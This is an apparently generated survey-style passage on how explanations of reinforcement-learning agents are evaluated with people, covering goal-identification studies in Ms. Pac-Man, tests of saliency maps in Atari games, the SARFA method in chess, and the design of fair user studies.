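The objection to subgoals is weaker for layered agents, because the high-level policy outputs a subgoal that researchers can record. But if an explanation displays the subgoal, asking people to name it gives them the answer in advance. For a robot arm moving a box, it would be better to ask where the box will be in two seconds. Dot-to-Dot showed that this position can differ from the displayed subgoal.

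Gyevnar and Towers still see ratings as a useful complement to objective measures. People may not use an explanation they find exhausting, even if they are able to.

### Which goal is Ms. Pac-Man pursuing?

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tried the goal test on 100 people. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and then ghosts, and one for surviving. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to die quickly.

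Participants saw a game situation and an explanation of one agent's behaviour, then chose that agent's goal from the four. Every situation appeared with all four agents, so the situation alone gave no clue, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation:

- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training
- a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps
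- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a saliency map made with a method called SARFA.

In the table, "confident" includes "very confident", and people rated their understanding from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 correct | Answers given confidently | Confident answers that were correct | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 44 | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
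| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 9 | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 8 | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

If everyone had guessed, about five people in 100 would have got at least three answers right. Only the video was clearly better than guessing for every goal. Most of the reward forecast's advantage came from the agent that tried to die. Only that agent had negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs, and they did so 50.5% of the time. For the other three goals, they were right about 30% of the time.

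The saliency maps led people towards particular wrong answers, and the most common choice was incorrect for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that, for a given goal, the network relies on different parts of the screen from the ones people think matter.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. Across all four explanations, they were confident or very confident in 859 of 1,600 answers, and 38% of these were correct, compared with 31% of the rest. Their ratings of the explanations were no better a guide to accuracy. People thought they understood the next-action sentence almost as well as the video, although they did little better than guessing with it. They gave the reward forecast the lowest ratings, although it came second in accuracy. According to Towers and colleagues, two earlier studies of agents trained with different rewards also found that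 people performed poorly but were highly confident.

The result is encouraging for explanations that use trajectories, but it doesn't show that trajectory attribution works. The program chose each video because it resembled the current situation, whether or not that experience had influenced the agent. The study did not test an ordinary clip of the agent continuing from the current situation, which might have worked just as well. The video was also the only explanation that showed motion, so its advantage may come partly from the format.

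The ranking also depends on what participants are asked. The next-action sentence could do little to help them identify the goal, because a single move to the left is compatible with all four goals. If they had been asked to predict the next action, the same sentence would have given them the answer.

Towers and colleagues point out several weaknesses in their study. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and the study had no attention checks. The agents also made moves that looked odd for their goals, which could have misled even participants who understood the explanations.

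### Clips, graphs and trust

*The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, a thesis by Pierson, also used Ms. Pac-Man. It compared video clips chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with explanations built from data about the agents' play. Each of the 232 participants saw clips, the data-based explanation or a combination of the two. For two agents, they predicted the agent's next moves, identified the parts of the maze that mattered to it, named risks and judged its overall ability.

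People gave more correct answers with the data-based explanations, but the most helpful kind varied with the context. A graph can summarize hundreds of encounters with ghosts, while a viewer sees only a handful in the clips, so the advantage may come from the amount of experience covered as much as from the format.

Pierson also found that people's trust in their assessments did not directly match how well they performed, and recommends measuring trust and effectiveness separately. The related 2024 journal article by Pierson and colleagues compared four explanations, which Saulières lists as HIGHLIGHTS clips, clips with saliency maps, graphs that summarise behaviour, and graphs with saliency maps.

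### How newer studies test people

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested people with questions that have right answers. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered questions about how several agents coordinate their work. They did better with a summary designed to show cooperation than with separate graphs for each agent, and took about as long. With the separate graphs, they had to work out the coordination themselves.

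The 29 participants in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) predicted an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. Practice could raise the second score, so comparing different kinds of explanation is more informative than comparing scores with and without one. The study used a human expert's explanations as an upper limit and explanations from a fixed template as a lower limit. Another aim was to test whether false details in an explanation make people's predictions worse.

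*CausalXRL* (2026) asked experts to predict an agent's strategy in a war game. In one question, the enemy is building heavy units, and participants choose the agent's response from eight plans, such as building a barracks and then ranged units. One group could look back at earlier states. The other group could not, but got a diagram of causes and effects. If the diagram group did better despite having less history, that would be good evidence that the diagram helped, but if it did worse, the missing history could be the reason.

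*ReShap* (2026) tests prediction and trust separately. In the prediction task, participants look at an Atari game state and use a simplified, readable version of the policy to work out the action. This tests whether people can follow the readable version, but the original network may choose a different action. In the trust task, they watch clips of both versions playing and rate their trust in each from 1 to 5. The paper calls this trust calibration, but to learn whether that trust is justified, researchers would also have to check whether people trust an agent less when it is about to fail.

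People who train agents also have to decide whether an update has improved the agent, and a wrong judgement could lead them to keep a worse one. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants gave feedback to a grid-world agent and then compared its old and new policies using different kinds of demonstration.

### The lesson of saliency maps

Researchers found saliency maps convincing and relied on them for years before testing them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had further experimental support. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

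Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, based on watching saliency maps in two Atari games. Ordinary saliency methods blur or cover pixels, which produces images the game would never show. The team instead changed the game's state, for example by moving the bricks, and let the game draw the new image.

In Breakout, the saliency map highlights the area around a gap in the bricks, which suggests that the agent aims for such tunnels. To test this, the team shifted the bricks sideways. If the agent aims for tunnels, the highlighting should follow the tunnel. But it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, so it depended on the tunnel's location. The team didn't measure where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still have aimed at some tunnels.

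In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map highlights the score on the screen, which suggests that the agent uses it to find its way. To test this, the team froze the score, reset it, made it random or made it count down. The agent earned less reward, often because it died early, but the highlighting hardly changed. The changes in reward and in highlighting were weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.27).

Enemies in Amidar seemed to be highlighted more when they were close, which suggested that the agent was watching them. The recordings showed a weak relationship between distance and highlighting for one of the five enemies, but it disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away.

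None of the three claims was correct as stated, but the second was partly right. Changing the score did affect the agent, so the map correctly marked it as important. The map could not show how the agent used the score, or whether the change affected the agent only because the new numbers were unfamiliar to the network. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but cannot establish an explanation on their own.

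Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, object that these tests rely on people inspecting the maps. They instead apply two automatic tests from research on image classifiers to five saliency methods in four games. One test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what the agent learned. The other test starts with a fully obscured image and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the network's output should quickly approach its original value.

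These tests can show that a map highlights the right pixels. They do not address the main objection of Atrey and colleagues, which is to inferring claims such as "the agent is aiming at the tunnel" from those pixels. Huber and colleagues also warn that studies with people may measure only how convincing the maps look, so a map needs both these tests and studies with people.

Better maps can help with some tasks. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, introduced SARFA, which highlights only what matters for the chosen action. The program removes a feature, such as a chess piece, and calculates

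S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

Here Δp is the drop in the chosen action's share of a softmax over all the Q-values. K is 1 if the other actions keep the same shares relative to one another, and smaller if they don't. Suppose three moves have Q-values of 2, 1 and 1. If removing a knight lowers the best move's Q-value to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, that move's share falls from 0.58 to 0.33, and the knight scores 0.39. If removing the queen lowers all three Q-values by 1, the shares stay the same and the queen scores 0.

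Forty skilled chess players solved 72% of puzzles when they saw SARFA maps for the correct move and 57% without a map. With two older kinds of map, they solved only 41% and 25%, so a poor map was worse than none. (The paper's text calls one of the older maps slightly better than no map, which contradicts these figures.)

In the later Ms. Pac-Man study, people using the same method did no better than guessing. The two results are compatible. A chess puzzle requires finding one good move, and the map highlights the pieces involved. An agent's goal depends on many moves, which a map of one moment doesn't show. The chess study also measured whether the map helped people play well, which they could do without understanding the agent.

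Combining explanations may help too. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested 124 people on their understanding of an agent in a simple strategy game. Only those who saw both saliency maps and a breakdown of expected rewards scored significantly higher than those who saw neither. Each explanation alone may still have a smaller effect that the study failed to detect.

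### What a fair comparison would need

Of the 238 papers that Saulières counts as directly about explaining these agents, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method. The survey also reports 55 papers with a user study.

Comparing explanations based on trajectories, memory and subgoals would require one agent that allows all three. The mug-hanging robot could work if it had layers and had learned offline from recordings. Suppose it is about to grip a mug by the handle, which gives it a 19% chance of hanging the mug, compared with 81% for the rim. One group of participants would see recordings that led the robot to prefer the handle, a second would see the two percentages, and a third would see a picture of the next subgoal, with the gripper at the handle.

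All the groups should see the same decisions, including some that end in failure, and have the same instructions, practice, time and incentive to try hard. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), for example, offered participants 30 cents for each agent they judged correctly. The explanations should be about equally long and, as far as possible, in the same format. Otherwise a video might do better just because people like watching videos.

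A control group without explanations would show how much people can work out from the scene alone. Other control groups would get explanations in the usual form but with the wrong content, such as random recordings, percentages from another decision or a subgoal from another episode. If people do just as well with those, the content of the real explanations isn't helping them.

Before recruiting participants, researchers should also check that the explanations are correct by retraining the agent without the recordings, running the robot many times and changing the subgoal. Otherwise, a low score could mean that people misunderstood the explanation, or that they understood it but it was wrong.

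The choice of questions can decide the winner, because each explanation makes a different question easy.

| Question | Explanation with an advantage |
|---|---|
| Where will the gripper go next? | Subgoal |
| Will the mug end up on the hook? | Probability of success |
| Which recordings should the developer remove to change the grip? | Trajectory attribution |
| What will the robot do if the mug is upside down? | None directly |

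Researchers should report the results for each kind of question separately, because a single average would mostly reflect how many of each kind they had included. They should also record how confident people are in each answer, since a developer who is confidently wrong about the upside-down mug may let the robot try it.
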